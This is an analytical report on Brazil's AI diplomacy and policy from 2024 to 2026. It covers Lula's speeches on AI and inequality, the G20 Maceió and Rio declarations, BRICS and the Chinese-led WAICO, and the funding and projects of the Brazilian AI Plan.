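# Brazil's AI governance agenda and its 2024 G20 presidency

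## Brazil's aims and Lula's argument about AI and inequality

Since 2024 Brazil has pursued an agenda on artificial intelligence (AI) with four parts. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva argues, at home and abroad, that AI may deepen inequality between and within countries. In 2024 Brazil chaired the G20, a forum of large economies, where it negotiated a ministerial text called the Maceió declaration. The government also has an investment programme, the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan 2024–2028 (the AI Plan). Congress is considering Senate Bill 2338/2023 (the AI bill), a proposed general law on the technology.

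Lula belongs to the left-wing Workers' Party. He governed from 2003 to 2010 and returned to office in 2023. On 25 October 2026 he won another term, beating Flávio Bolsonaro, son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, by 51.79 to 48.21 percent of valid votes, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Flávio Bolsonaro called for the election to be annulled. The new term starts on 5 January 2027. Lula will have to work with a conservative Congress, which matters much more for the AI bill than for his speeches.

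Lula often speaks for the "Global South", a loose political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It has no official list of members and no appointed spokesman. In New Delhi in February 2026, Lula called Brazil and India the two largest democracies in the Global South, according to a statement from the Brazilian presidency (Planalto, 2026). The closest thing the Global South has to an organisation is BRICS, a group of emerging powers founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China. South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and others joined later. Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025.

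The G20 brings rich and developing countries together. Its members are 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. It decides by consensus and makes no binding law. The chair changes every year and picks the year's priorities, convenes the ministers and steers the drafting. Brazil held the chair in 2024, and Lula's government made digital inclusion and AI governance central items, as Dias (2026) recounts in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*. Lula also launched a Global Alliance against Hunger and Poverty that year, which suggests he wanted people to see the AI item as part of a programme about inequality. Brazil could put a subject before the G20, but any member could block an agreement by withholding consent.

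### The argument

Lula has not set out the whole argument in any one of the main speeches. Taken together, though, they contain four claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. A small number of companies, based in an even smaller number of countries, control the computing power, data and capital that AI requires.
2. Their control draws income and political power towards them and away from the countries where the users live.
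3. A country acting alone cannot correct this.
4. Governments should therefore govern AI together, with developing countries taking part, and the United Nations is the proper place to do it.

Lula's speech in New Delhi in February 2026 gives the fullest account of how income moves. He said that citizens, firms and public bodies generate data, which a handful of conglomerates appropriate without an equivalent return of value or income to the countries of origin. In the extracts printed in IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026), he also named computing capacity, infrastructure and capital as crucial elements. He expects the gap to widen, presumably because a country that lacks all of these has few means of catching up.

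Lula argues that AI affects political power through what people read and see. He describes algorithms as part of a "complex power structure" and says false content made with AI can distort elections. Asianet Newsable's *Lula calls for global AI governance to prevent deepening inequalities* reports him saying that the business model of the large technology firms relies on exploiting personal data and on sensationalist content that feeds political radicalisation.

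Lula's argument concerns inequality between countries more than inequality within them. He did say at the BRICS summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025 that AI must not become a tool of manipulation "in the hands of millionaires", as D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, and in New Delhi he mentioned the exploitation of labour. But he did not explain in his UN speeches of 2024 and 2025 how AI would change wages or jobs within a country, or whether a Brazilian call-centre worker, for example, has more to fear from it than a Brazilian lawyer.

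Of the four claims, the claim that national rules fall short has the least support. Lula said in New Delhi that AI will deepen historical inequalities "without collective action", but this asserts the claim more than it explains it. A plausible reason is that Brazil can punish a foreign company for what it does in Brazil, but Brazilian law cannot by itself give the country a share of the chips, models and profits located elsewhere.

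That reason is in tension with another of Lula's themes, digital sovereignty, which means a state's ability to make and enforce its own rules for data, platforms and AI, and to control some of the technology it depends on. A state with that ability can achieve quite a lot through national rules. One can reconcile the two ideas by using national law to regulate how companies behave and international cooperation to address who owns the technology. Lula tends to move from one to the other without saying so.

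### What Lula asked for, from 2024 to 2026

The best-known statement of Lula's argument is his speech opening the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2024. Six sentences of the official English transcript, Lula da Silva's *Speech by President Lula* (2024), deal with AI. He said that growing asymmetries were leading to a "true oligopoly of knowledge", with unprecedented concentration in the hands of a few people and companies. He wanted an "emancipatory" AI that would respect human rights, protect personal data, strengthen cultural diversity and serve peace. He ended the passage by calling for intergovernmental governance of AI "in which all States have a seat", but did not specify what that governance should contain.

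Lula was therefore speaking for two constituencies. He wanted a seat for every state, but he also wanted AI that "reflects the Global South". The Portuguese original, in the United Nations' *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU* (2024), uses a more vivid phrase, "a cara do Sul Global" ("the face of the Global South").

In the speech, Lula treated AI as one more case of an old complaint, that poor countries live under arrangements they had little part in making. Immediately after the passage on AI, he objected that African countries borrow at rates up to eight times Germany's, then demanded that developing countries have more say in running the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Later he called the exclusion of Latin America and Africa from permanent seats on the Security Council an echo of colonial domination.

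A year later, Lula gave AI only one sentence in his speech to the UN General Assembly. On 23 September 2025 he said that, to mitigate the risks of AI, Brazil was betting on multilateral governance in line with the Global Digital Compact. The Compact is a set of non-binding UN commitments on digital cooperation, which the Assembly had adopted in 2024 together with a broader document, the Pact for the Future. Lula had complained in 2024 of the Pact's "limited scope", but he now took the Compact as the standard. His sentence on AI did not mention inequality, and he made the claim for everybody rather than for developing countries.

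The Portuguese text of Lula da Silva's speech, *Discurso do presidente Lula na abertura do Debate Geral* (2025), devotes far more space to platforms than to AI. Lula said that the internet cannot be a land without law, that regulation does not restrict free expression, and that attacks on regulation provide cover for fraud, human trafficking and paedophilia. Speaking for Brazil, he discussed a law he had signed the week before to protect children online, and bills on competition in digital markets and on data centres. Near the end, in a passage about world order that was separate from his remarks on AI, he said that the voice of the Global South must be heard.

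Lula returned to inequality in his New Delhi speech of 19 February 2026. He was speaking at the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first in a developing country. Planalto's *Mission to India* (2026), the presidency's own page, carries in a headline his statement that when few control the algorithms and the digital infrastructure, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". He spoke of "our" citizens and "our territories", which in that setting meant the developing countries. He again proposed a universal remedy. ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance* quotes him asking for governance that is "multilateral, inclusive, and development-oriented", with the UN at its head. He also added a third beneficiary, the nation state. News On AIR's *Brazil Advocates Human-Centric AI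 to Strengthen Social Cohesion and Democracy* (2026) lists the "sovereignty of nations" among the things he wanted AI governance to strengthen.

Brazil is not a member of the G7, but in June Lula attended its enlarged meeting in France. He defended the digital sovereignty of Global South countries and demanded ethical and responsible conduct from large technology firms, according to Brasil de Fato's *No G7, Lula defende soberania digital do Sul Global* (2026). He cited Pix, the instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank, which is a sensible example because it is widely used digital infrastructure that a developing country built and controls. He also repeated his call for multilateral governance of AI. Inversor Latam's *Lula pide la gobernanza multilateral de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) adds that he wanted countries to be able to define their own paths of technological development.

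Lula addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, less than two weeks before the first round of Brazil's election. He said that "techno-oligarchs" want neoliberalism without rules, a line that Brasil de Fato used as the headline of *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026). He also attacked online betting and the six-day working week, both controversial in Brazil. His demand for rules applied to companies everywhere, but much of his material was domestic. US President Donald Trump spoke next. Pizarro (2026), in *Lula x Trump*, found the two men far apart on AI regulation, sovereignty, diplomacy and war, and pointed out that both were campaigning. Lula's remark that Brazil fits in nobody's backyard was aimed at Trump and useful with Brazilian voters.

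On the night of the runoff, Lula returned to the subject, saying that Brazil had defeated what he described as foreign interference through digital platforms and now needed stronger digital regulation. The text of an address for ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian nations, followed in November. The Rio Times' *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power Is a Threat* (2026) highlighted its statements that large technology companies cannot override any nation's sovereignty and that Brazil will not allow anyone to exploit its minerals without adding value in the country.

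By mid-2026, sovereignty and the conduct of technology firms had become Lula's main themes when he talked about AI. He had raised both in 2024, when he said that sovereignty includes the right to legislate, judge disputes and enforce rules in the digital environment, and criticised platforms that think themselves above the law. But those remarks came in a passage about the future of Latin America, a few sentences before he turned to AI. American pressure on Brazil's digital rules and an approaching election probably both contributed to this shift.

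The change of emphasis also changes the request, because a seat for every state implies that governments pool some authority, whereas the freedom to choose one's own technological path implies that each keeps it. Most governments want both, but a treaty that fully met the first demand would restrict that freedom.

### The warning that AI could escape control

On 25 June 2026, about a week after the G7 meeting, Lula spoke at a ceremony in Três Lagoas, Mato Grosso do Sul, where the state-controlled oil company Petrobras was restarting work on a fertiliser plant. He called AI a monster that would escape human knowledge and regulate itself. He said it would soon no longer need human beings, who would then lose control of something they had created. Emilio (2026), in *Lula alerta para risco da IA*, quotes him introducing the thought with "in my intuition".

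Lula was speaking here for humanity, and this worry differs from the one in the other speeches. An oligopoly of knowledge presupposes that the oligopolists are in control. If AI escapes human control, the owners in California lose control along with the users in São Paulo, and a fairer distribution of seats or chips would not by itself help.

Lula's warning that AI is a "monster" that will escape control does not seem to have led to any policy request. A government that based policy on the warning might ask for compulsory safety tests, limits on what developers may train, or an international body with the right to inspect, but the remarks Emilio quotes include no such request. Lula said that society must prepare, that he would rather deal with human intelligence, and that an algorithm has no heart and does not reach out to those most in need. Press coverage of his later speeches, to the UN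 in September and to ASEAN in November, was about companies and sovereignty. The "monster" remark is probably best read as a sincere aside to workers at a building site in Brazil. Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026) reported it alongside the fact that Brazil ranks second or third in the world for use of ChatGPT, depending on the measure.

### Does the argument hold?

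Lula's argument depends mainly on two claims that need different kinds of support: a factual claim that a few firms and countries dominate AI, and a political prediction that a UN-centred process would correct this.

Lula is right that AI is concentrated. American and Chinese companies build the leading models, and no Brazilian, Indian or African firm competes with them on those models. But he did not say how concentrated AI is in his 2024 and 2025 UN speeches, although he gave figures for hunger, debt and military spending. His claim also combines ownership of computing power, investment, control of data and profit, which could be concentrated to quite different degrees. A country's share of the world's AI computing would test the claim about computing power but provide very little evidence about profit.

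AI use is far more widespread than AI ownership. An Ipsos survey for Google, which Emilio cites, found that 71 percent of Brazilian adults who are online had used a chatbot, against a global average of 62 percent. Brazil has access to chatbots but lacks a share in supplying them, and the state itself is a large customer. Dias cites a 2025 study that put Brazilian public spending on Google products at more than $200 million over three and a half years. That figure illustrates dependence on one supplier but does not measure concentration worldwide.

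Lula may well be right that AI will, on balance, widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but the concentration of AI in a few companies only partly supports that forecast. He accepts that AI can raise productivity and improve medicine, public services, and food and energy security. If cheap access to foreign models raises incomes in poorer countries quickly enough, the gap could narrow even while a few companies take most of the profits.

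The summit where Lula made his claim about the UN most forcefully produced the New Delhi Declaration, which, as Dias points out, mentions neither the UN nor multilateralism. It calls instead for further international cooperation and "multistakeholder engagement", meaning arrangements in which companies take part in governance alongside states. Nearly 90 countries and organisations signed it, including Brazil, though Lula had reservations. India, the host, was the country Brazil most wanted as a partner. But Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation, told Dias that Narendra Modi's government had spent the previous year on an industrial policy of minerals, chips, data centres and training that suited the United States well. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the security of the AI supply chain that did not include Brazil.

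The main objection to Lula's argument is that the states and companies that hold the advantage have little reason to hand it to a UN process, and the developing countries that would gain from one do not act together. CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India* harshly criticises the Global South for excelling at rhetoric while avoiding collective action, and says Brazil may end up isolated. Even if every state got a seat, each would gain a voice in writing rules, but not necessarily data centres, trained engineers or a share of the profits. Lula has said much more about who should decide than about what they should redistribute.

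Lula argues that the UN is the only universal forum for governing AI. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he named two alternatives, the Chinese initiative for an international organisation on AI cooperation and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7, and said that neither could replace the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports him, and told the same summit that the future of AI cannot be left to a handful of countries or "the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026).

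The case for the UN is strong on which forum has the best claim to set rules for everyone, because small states that no club invites have a seat in the General Assembly. It does not show that the UN would work, and Lula has supplied some of the evidence against it. He told the Assembly in September 2026 that the UN was at its most critical moment since he first spoke there in 2003 and that its credibility "has never been so low", according to the translation in *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly* (Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026). A defender could fairly answer that he was blaming the Security Council, where a veto can block action, and that an AI process would belong to the Assembly, which has no veto. But the Assembly's resolutions are generally not binding, so the lack of a veto is less of an advantage than it seems.

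China is also courting these countries, with more tangible offers. CEBRI's *Discursos do Brasil, Estados Unidos e China na Assembleia Geral* (2025) records that Premier Li Qiang endorsed a central role for the UN in 2025 while also promoting a Chinese-proposed organisation for AI cooperation. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping warned against letting AI create a "new historical injustice", language similar to Lula's, and announced initiatives for the Global South, according to Brasil de Fato's *Xi Jinping pede que IA não crie 'nova injustiça histórica'* (2026). A government short of computing power and engineers may agree fully with Lula about the UN and still turn first to whoever offers to help it develop them.

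## What the G20 agreed in Maceió and how other countries responded

On 13 September 2024, the G20's digital economy ministers met in Maceió, on Brazil's north-eastern coast, and agreed a declaration on "digital inclusion for all". It covers AI, internet connectivity, digital government and "information integrity", which mostly concerns online disinformation.

Officials had discussed all four during the year in the G20's Digital Economy Working Group. Brazil chaired the group but needed the consent of every member, including the United States and China. Three international organisations helped with the annexes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, worked on connectivity indicators, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, worked on principles for digital identity. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education,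 science and culture, contributed to the annexes on information integrity and AI.

### What the ministers promised

Paragraphs 17 to 23 of the G20's Maceió declaration (2024) and the last of its four annexes deal with AI. The declaration's verbs matter as much as its topics, because a government can be criticized for not following through on a commitment but promises nothing by welcoming a document.

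| Verb | What ministers attached to it | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Commit, or reaffirm a commitment | Using AI "for good and for all"; AI policies that are risk-based, human-centric, development-oriented and friendly to innovation; further discussion of AI and inequality | 17, 19 |
| Recognise or acknowledge | Gaps in AI capacity within and between countries, and the need to narrow them; two UN resolutions on AI | 18, 20 |
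| Call for | International cooperation, notably on capacity building, joint research and voluntary technology transfer | 21 |
| Underscore the importance of | Developing countries' ability to build expertise and use data, computing power and open-source technology | 21 |
| Encourage | Further exchange on the use of AI in various sectors | 22 |
| Welcome | Annex 4, on "enabling resources" | 19 |
| Record that Brazil presented or hosted | A toolkit for assessing a country's readiness for AI; a report on AI in public services; a side event | 21–23 |

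In their firmest wording, ministers committed to risk-based policies, meaning stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm, but only in ways "consistent with applicable legal frameworks", which include each country's existing law. This required little change, because most G20 governments could claim to be doing it already.

Paragraph 20 comes closest to Lula's argument. Ministers acknowledged disparities within countries and between developed and developing ones, and said that AI systems should seek to reflect a diverse range of languages, cultures and places, using representative data. They did not mention that AI is concentrated in a few companies, which is where Lula's argument starts. They mentioned the readiness toolkit, which UNESCO helped to produce, only as something the Brazilian presidency had presented, and no government committed to using it.

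Annex 4 has more substance but less authority, since it attributes its recommendations to the Brazilian presidency. "Enabling resources" are the things a country needs to develop or use AI: infrastructure, skilled people, research capacity, data on local languages and cultures, suitable institutions and a lively business sector. The annex finds that few G20 countries have detailed strategies for measuring their total spending on AI research, which makes the gap hard to measure. Its three recommendations are compatible national rules, investment in infrastructure and training, and flexible governance frameworks. The second includes targeted support for low- and middle-income countries so that they can determine "their own digital and AI future", an idea close to digital sovereignty. The annex does not specify who should pay for this support.

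Neither the AI paragraphs nor annex 4 includes a sum of money, a deadline or a duty to report. The declaration has two targets for 2030, one on the digital gender gap and one on legal identity, but both are in other chapters and come from earlier agreements.

### Technology transfer, on whose terms?

In paragraph 21, ministers called for technology transfer that is "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms". This request would matter most to a country without an AI industry. For example, a health ministry in a poor country might want to run an American company's model for reading chest X-rays on its own computers and adapt it to local patients. The ministry can point out that the G20, including the US government, has called for this kind of cooperation, and that the stated aim is for developing countries to take part in developing AI as well as using it.

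The company can still refuse, because the transfer is voluntary. If it agrees, it can set a high price, forbid any adaptation, or offer paid access over the internet instead of handing over the model. The US government has no duty to press the company or subsidise the deal. If the ministry cannot accept the terms, the transfer does not go ahead, and neither the company nor the US government has broken a promise.

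The agreement gave developing countries an argument for access to the technology, but its holders still decide whether to share it. heise online's headline, *G20 countries want to guarantee equal opportunities in and with AI worldwide*, overstates the text, which guarantees nothing. Still, a call for compulsory transfer would almost certainly have failed to win consensus, and companies might respond to compulsion by staying out of poorer markets.

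The wording also leaves buyers free to bargain. In April 2026 Brazil's science ministry and Serpro, the federal data-processing company, signed an agreement with the Chinese firm iFlytek. According to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026), the minister said the agreement should ensure the transfer of knowledge to Brazil. This is voluntary transfer on mutually agreed terms, and it may work well for a country with more than 200 million people and a large public sector. A smaller country such as Togo has much less to offer a supplier. The formula Brazil negotiated therefore suits Brazil better than it suits most of the countries Lula speaks for.

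### What the leaders kept and what civil society wanted

The G20's heads of government met in Rio de Janeiro on 18 and 19 November 2024. In the AI chapter of the G20's Rio declaration (2024), they repeated the concern about digital divides within and between countries and the call for capacity building. They left out the most specific requests from Maceió, which were about technology transfer, joint research, computing power and open-source technology. They also said they would seek a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

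Brazil did make some gains in Rio. The leaders agreed to promote further discussion of international AI governance that includes both developed and developing countries, and recognised the UN's role in AI cooperation "alongside other existing fora". This was a modest gain, because Lula wants the UN in charge. The leaders also welcomed a decision by labour ministers to write guidelines on the use of AI at work. The Brazilian government's *Information Integrity* credits this partly to the L20, the G20's forum for trade unions, which had argued for protecting workers.

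The unions had wanted much more. On 10 September, three days before the Maceió meeting, their forum (L20) and those for civil society (C20), think tanks (T20) and women (W20) issued a joint statement on AI. They named it after São Luís, where the working group had met in June and where a T20 event had laid the groundwork for the statement, as Data Privacy Brasil's *G20 Engagement Groups Issue Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains.

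The *São Luís Declaration* (2024), issued by the C20, L20, T20 and W20, differs from the ministers' text mainly in specifying who should do what. Developers and users of high-risk AI would have to disclose their assessments of its effects on human rights, open their systems to external audits and give qualified researchers access to data. Rich countries would use their aid commitments to help fund developing countries' participation. Governments would reform intellectual property law, because the four groups believe that trade secrets stifle innovation and make AI systems impossible to explain. Workers would get collective bargaining and shorter hours without a pay cut. The groups also drew attention to people who label data for AI companies, often in extremely precarious jobs, a kind of inequality within countries that Lula mostly leaves out of his speeches.

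They also wanted the G20 to support a UN scientific panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and based in the Global South. The UN was in the process of creating such a panel by mid-2025, but the Maceió ministers had not asked for it. The ministers "took note" of the outside groups' efforts as inputs to future work and named six groups, but not the L20.

### South Africa's year, the American chair and BRICS

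South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025 and created a task force on AI and data governance. The task force's ministerial-level meeting in Cape Town in September ended with the G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), and the Digital Economy Working Group also ended its year with a chair's statement. A chair's statement is the presidency's account of a meeting, and does not require every member to agree to each sentence. Brazil had persuaded ministers to agree on a text, which by comparison looks more impressive than the text's contents suggest.

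The Cape Town statement goes further than Maceió by affirming that jurisdictions are entitled to regulate AI, subject to international law. A summary of an associated workshop also goes further, recording that technology companies were encouraged to contribute to national AI development, including where they extract value from data. Lula made a similar point in New Delhi five months later.

In November 2025 the leaders met in Johannesburg, but the United States stayed away. In the G20's Johannesburg declaration, they recalled the Rio text and again recognised the UN alongside other forums. They also welcomed an AI for Africa Initiative, a platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, and encouraged access to computing power in African countries. Both the initiative and the contributions of money and expertise are voluntary. The South African presidency said it had built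 on the development agendas of Indonesia, India and Brazil, according to Brasil de Fato's *G20 concludes 2025 summit with unified commitments on climate action* (2025). The United States took the chair for 2026, with no obligation to continue any of this.

The other BRICS countries were more sympathetic to Brazil's agenda. In Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, BRICS leaders issued a statement devoted entirely to the governance of civilian AI and called for the UN to have the central role. They supported every country's right to make its own rules and build its own technology. They wanted easier access to AI's "critical components", fewer barriers to research finance, and technical standards that do not shut out smaller companies and developing economies. They also mentioned technology transfer without the word "voluntary", but did not require anyone to provide it.

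The BRICS leaders went further than the G20's AI chapters on the concentration of control over AI. They warned that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work, could worsen inequality and create new forms of dependence if a few actors controlled it. They also declared that governments must avoid fragmentation and duplication in global AI governance "at all costs". China endorsed this declaration but founded a new organisation a year later.

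### The new organisation in Shanghai and the pledge in Antalya

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered there. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation and global governance.

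Brazil was one of the 29 countries that signed the treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. This was initially unclear because the Chinese ministry named only five of the other signatories, and Brazil was not among them. Zol FM's *China impulsa la gobernanza global de la IA* relied on the Russian agency Sputnik for Brazil's inclusion. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which draws on Reuters, lists Brazil as a founding member. So does *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), published by Forum Macao, a body for cooperation between China and Portuguese-speaking countries.

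Countries that sign the agreement must still ratify it. In November a Chinese spokesman said that China was taking the lead in ratifying the agreement and that it had 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying the ministry's briefing. In Brazil, Congress, where Lula's opponents are strong, must normally approve a treaty like this before it can be ratified.

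Brazil's decision to sign WAICO's founding agreement is in tension with its earlier diplomacy. Five months earlier Lula had said that the Chinese initiative could not replace the UN, and a year earlier Brazil had hosted the summit that condemned duplication. Brazil could reply that it sees WAICO as a source of training and technology, and that Guterres attended the signing. Those are reasonable points, but by signing the agreement Brazil also accepted that the organisation would have a role in governance.

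Brazil made its most recent commitment on 16 November 2026, when it joined the Antalya Pledge on AI at COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. The Turkish presidency launched the pledge with the ITU and UNESCO. It covers data centres' energy and water use and the effects of automation on employment. Máximo (2026) reports in *Brasil assina na COP31 pacto global por IA sustentável e empregos* that Hermano Tercius, Brazil's telecommunications secretary, stressed the protection of workers whose jobs AI might replace.

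The COP31 AI pledge is voluntary and open to companies as well as governments. Each signatory sets its own deadlines and percentages for environmental transparency, according to Startupi's *Compromisso de IA da COP31 adota metas voluntárias* (2026). This goes slightly further than the Maceió agreement, because others can check whether a country has met a target it publishes. Brazil also used the conference to discuss a planned institute on AI and climate change. The institute would be based in Brazil and help developing countries build their own tools for managing water, preventing disasters and monitoring the environment. It is one of the few items in this diplomacy that Brazil itself would provide to other countries.

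### Do developing countries want the same things?

The evidence for shared interests is that governments kept making the same requests. In Maceió, at the BRICS summit and in Johannesburg, they asked for training, access to computing power and a say in international decisions. In Maceió they also asked for data that represents more of the world's languages and cultures. BRICS leaders asked for multilingual datasets, and participants at the Cape Town meeting asked for datasets in indigenous and local languages. Even the phrase "AI for good and for all" comes from India's G20 year in 2023. A country without these resources or a say in decisions has good reason to ask for them, whatever its ideology.

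But the repetition can mislead, because diplomats reuse agreed language to make the next agreement easier, and because UNESCO supported the work of both the Brazilian and South African presidencies. Rich countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, also accepted the Maceió declaration, so its wording is little evidence of what poor countries in particular want.

Joining WAICO is better evidence, because governments that join a Chinese-led body risk irritating Washington. Ten African and twelve Asian countries were among the first 29 signatories. Eight more states signed at the end of July, including Togo, Tanzania, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Many developing countries evidently want help with AI enough to join a new organisation to get it.

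India did not join. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, suggests security concerns and geopolitical alignments as possible reasons, and warns that India risks isolation. India is the most populous developing country and has a large technology industry, so its absence seriously weakens any claim that the Global South has a common position.

On AI regulation, Brazil, India, China and South Africa agree mainly on sovereignty, which all four can endorse because it lets each country set its own rules. Lula's government supports a general AI law. India's November 2025 guidelines rely mostly on existing law, while China has had binding rules for generative AI services since 2023. South Africa defended the right to regulate during its G20 presidency but did not propose a common model.

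These countries differ more on the UN's role. Brazil wants the UN to lead. China endorses this and has also set up an organisation in Shanghai. India, as a member of BRICS, accepted a central role for the UN, but left that role out of the New Delhi Declaration seven months later. South Africa's Johannesburg text kept the Rio formula, in which the UN is one forum among several. This may understate South Africa's own preference, because a G20 chair has to write what the other members will accept.

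These countries differ most in their ties to suppliers. India has joined the American-led Pax Silica. China is itself a supplier and gains when other developing countries buy its equipment and adopt its models, so its interest in their "capacity" is partly commercial. Brazil deals with both sides. In May 2025 it signed a memorandum with China that covers datasets, security risks and joint training of models, according to Forum Macao's *Agreements between Brazil and China seek AI and digital economy cooperation* (2025). A Brazilian ministry, the MGI, later signed the *California Brazil Declaration of Intentions* (2025), agreeing to cooperate with California on AI for public services and the environment. In August 2026 Lula announced a supercomputing partnership with Huawei and iFlytek. South Africa sought computing power and investment for Africa through long-term partnerships, and the texts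 from its presidency favour neither American nor Chinese suppliers.

Developing countries also compete with each other when someone has to supply what they all want. All of them can benefit from a better Swahili dataset or a fairer technical standard, but a data centre, a grant or an institute's headquarters goes to one place. The AI for Africa Initiative does not directly benefit Brazil, and a climate institute in Brazil creates research jobs there rather than in Kenya. Brazil has good evidence that developing countries lack many of the same things, but much less evidence that they agree on who should supply them or would let Brazil negotiate on their behalf.

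## The Brazilian AI Plan: money, projects and delivery

In March 2024, while Brazil was chairing the G20, Lula asked the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the president, for a national plan on AI. Six workshops followed, with 300 participants from government, business, universities and civil society. The resulting proposal, Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), went before the council on 29 July. It proposed investing R$23.03 billion by 2028, about €3.9 billion at the August 2026 exchange rate. The final version came out in June 2025, according to IIA-LNCC's *Final Version* (2025), a notice from a research institute. The plan added projects and money to the principles and priorities Brazil had set out in its 2021 AI strategy.

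### What the plan would pay for

The July 2024 version has 54 actions under five headings, which the government calls axes. It also has 31 smaller "immediate-impact" actions that were already under way or nearly ready to start.

| Part of the plan | Budget | Share | One project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and development | R$5.79 billion | 25.1% | A supercomputer among the world's five fastest (R$1.8 billion) |
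| Training | R$1.15 billion | 5.0% | New degree courses in AI, with at least 5,000 places within three years (R$183 million) |
| Public services | R$1.76 billion | 7.6% | A "sovereign cloud" run by public bodies, to hold classified government data by 2027 (R$1 billion) |
| Business innovation | R$13.79 billion | 59.9% | Data centres running on renewable energy, with priority for the north and north-east (R$2.3 billion) |
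| Regulation and governance | R$103 million | 0.4% | A research centre on algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI (R$40 million) |
| Immediate-impact actions | R$435 million | 1.9% | AI to help public hospitals diagnose strokes, pneumonia and cancer, in 20 hospitals by the second year (R$60 million) |

Business innovation takes 60 percent of the money, but two-thirds of that is Action 48, which provides R$9.1 billion in loans for AI projects that serve the government's industrial policy, Nova Indústria Brasil. The target is at least 500 projects by 2028, an average of no more than R$18 million each. The money comes from two wider lending programmes, so a factory that borrows to install AI inspection cameras might well have got the same loan without an AI plan. Without Action 48, the plan shrinks to R$13.9 billion, and infrastructure replaces business innovation as the largest part, at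 42 percent.

The tiny share for regulation is weak evidence of the government's priorities, because guides, research networks and an observatory are cheap compared with data centres, and none of the five actions under this heading pays for the regulator proposed in the AI bill. The lack of money for retraining workers is more telling. The council put a retraining programme, aimed especially at people affected by automation, on a separate list of actions that still had no source of funding, even though the president warns that AI may deepen inequality.

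### Where the R$23 billion comes from

Credit makes up R$12.72 billion, or 55 percent, of the plan's funding. Most of the lenders are public: BNDES, the national development bank, and the FNDCT, the national fund for scientific and technological development, which gives grants and also finances loans through the agency Finep. FNDCT grants provide R$5.57 billion (24 percent) and the federal budget R$2.90 billion (13 percent). Private firms, state companies and other sources supply the remaining 8 percent.

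Grants and budget money together come to R$8.47 billion, about R$1.7 billion a year. This is a better guide to public spending than the headline total, which includes loans that borrowers are supposed to repay, although subsidised interest and bad debts also cost the state money. It is unclear how much of the R$8.47 billion is new. The FNDCT would have given grants to science in any case, and the federal budget figure was a projection that each year's budget had to confirm. More than a fifth of the immediate-impact money was a R$92.5 million loan to Take Blip, a chatbot company whose product was already in commercial use when the council met.

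*Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*, an undated official presentation by Valadares, a science ministry director, gives a second total of R$23.23 billion. It lists R$1.96 billion for public services instead of R$1.76 billion, which accounts for the whole difference. It also dates the overall budget 2025–29 instead of 2024–28, but keeps the old dates for individual actions. If the later dates are right, the government has extended its deadline by a year.

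By the council's own comparison, Brazil planned to invest about as much per year as Germany, which had R$29 billion over seven years, though the Brazilian figure includes a lot of lending. China had R$306 billion for data centres in 2024 alone, 13 times Brazil's five-year total. The gap has probably widened since, because the leading firms and countries have sharply increased their spending.

### The supercomputer

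The council wanted to upgrade Santos Dumont, a supercomputer that the National Laboratory for Scientific Computing (LNCC) runs in Petrópolis, near Rio de Janeiro. It aimed for the machine to rank among the world's five fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list within five years.

On 20 August 2026 Lula announced a rather different plan, under which the LNCC will run a new supercomputer in Macaíba, near Natal in the north-east (Vilela, 2026, *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*). The government chose the region for its renewable energy and to narrow the technological gap with the rest of Brazil. The budget has fallen from R$1.8 billion to just under R$1 billion, and the science minister, Luciana Santos, now speaks of a top-ten ranking.

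The planned capacity is 7,200 petaflops, compared with 27 for Santos Dumont (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). The comparison probably overstates the new machine's advantage. Suppliers usually quote the speed of AI computers for low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for training models, while the TOP500 ranks machines on high-precision arithmetic.

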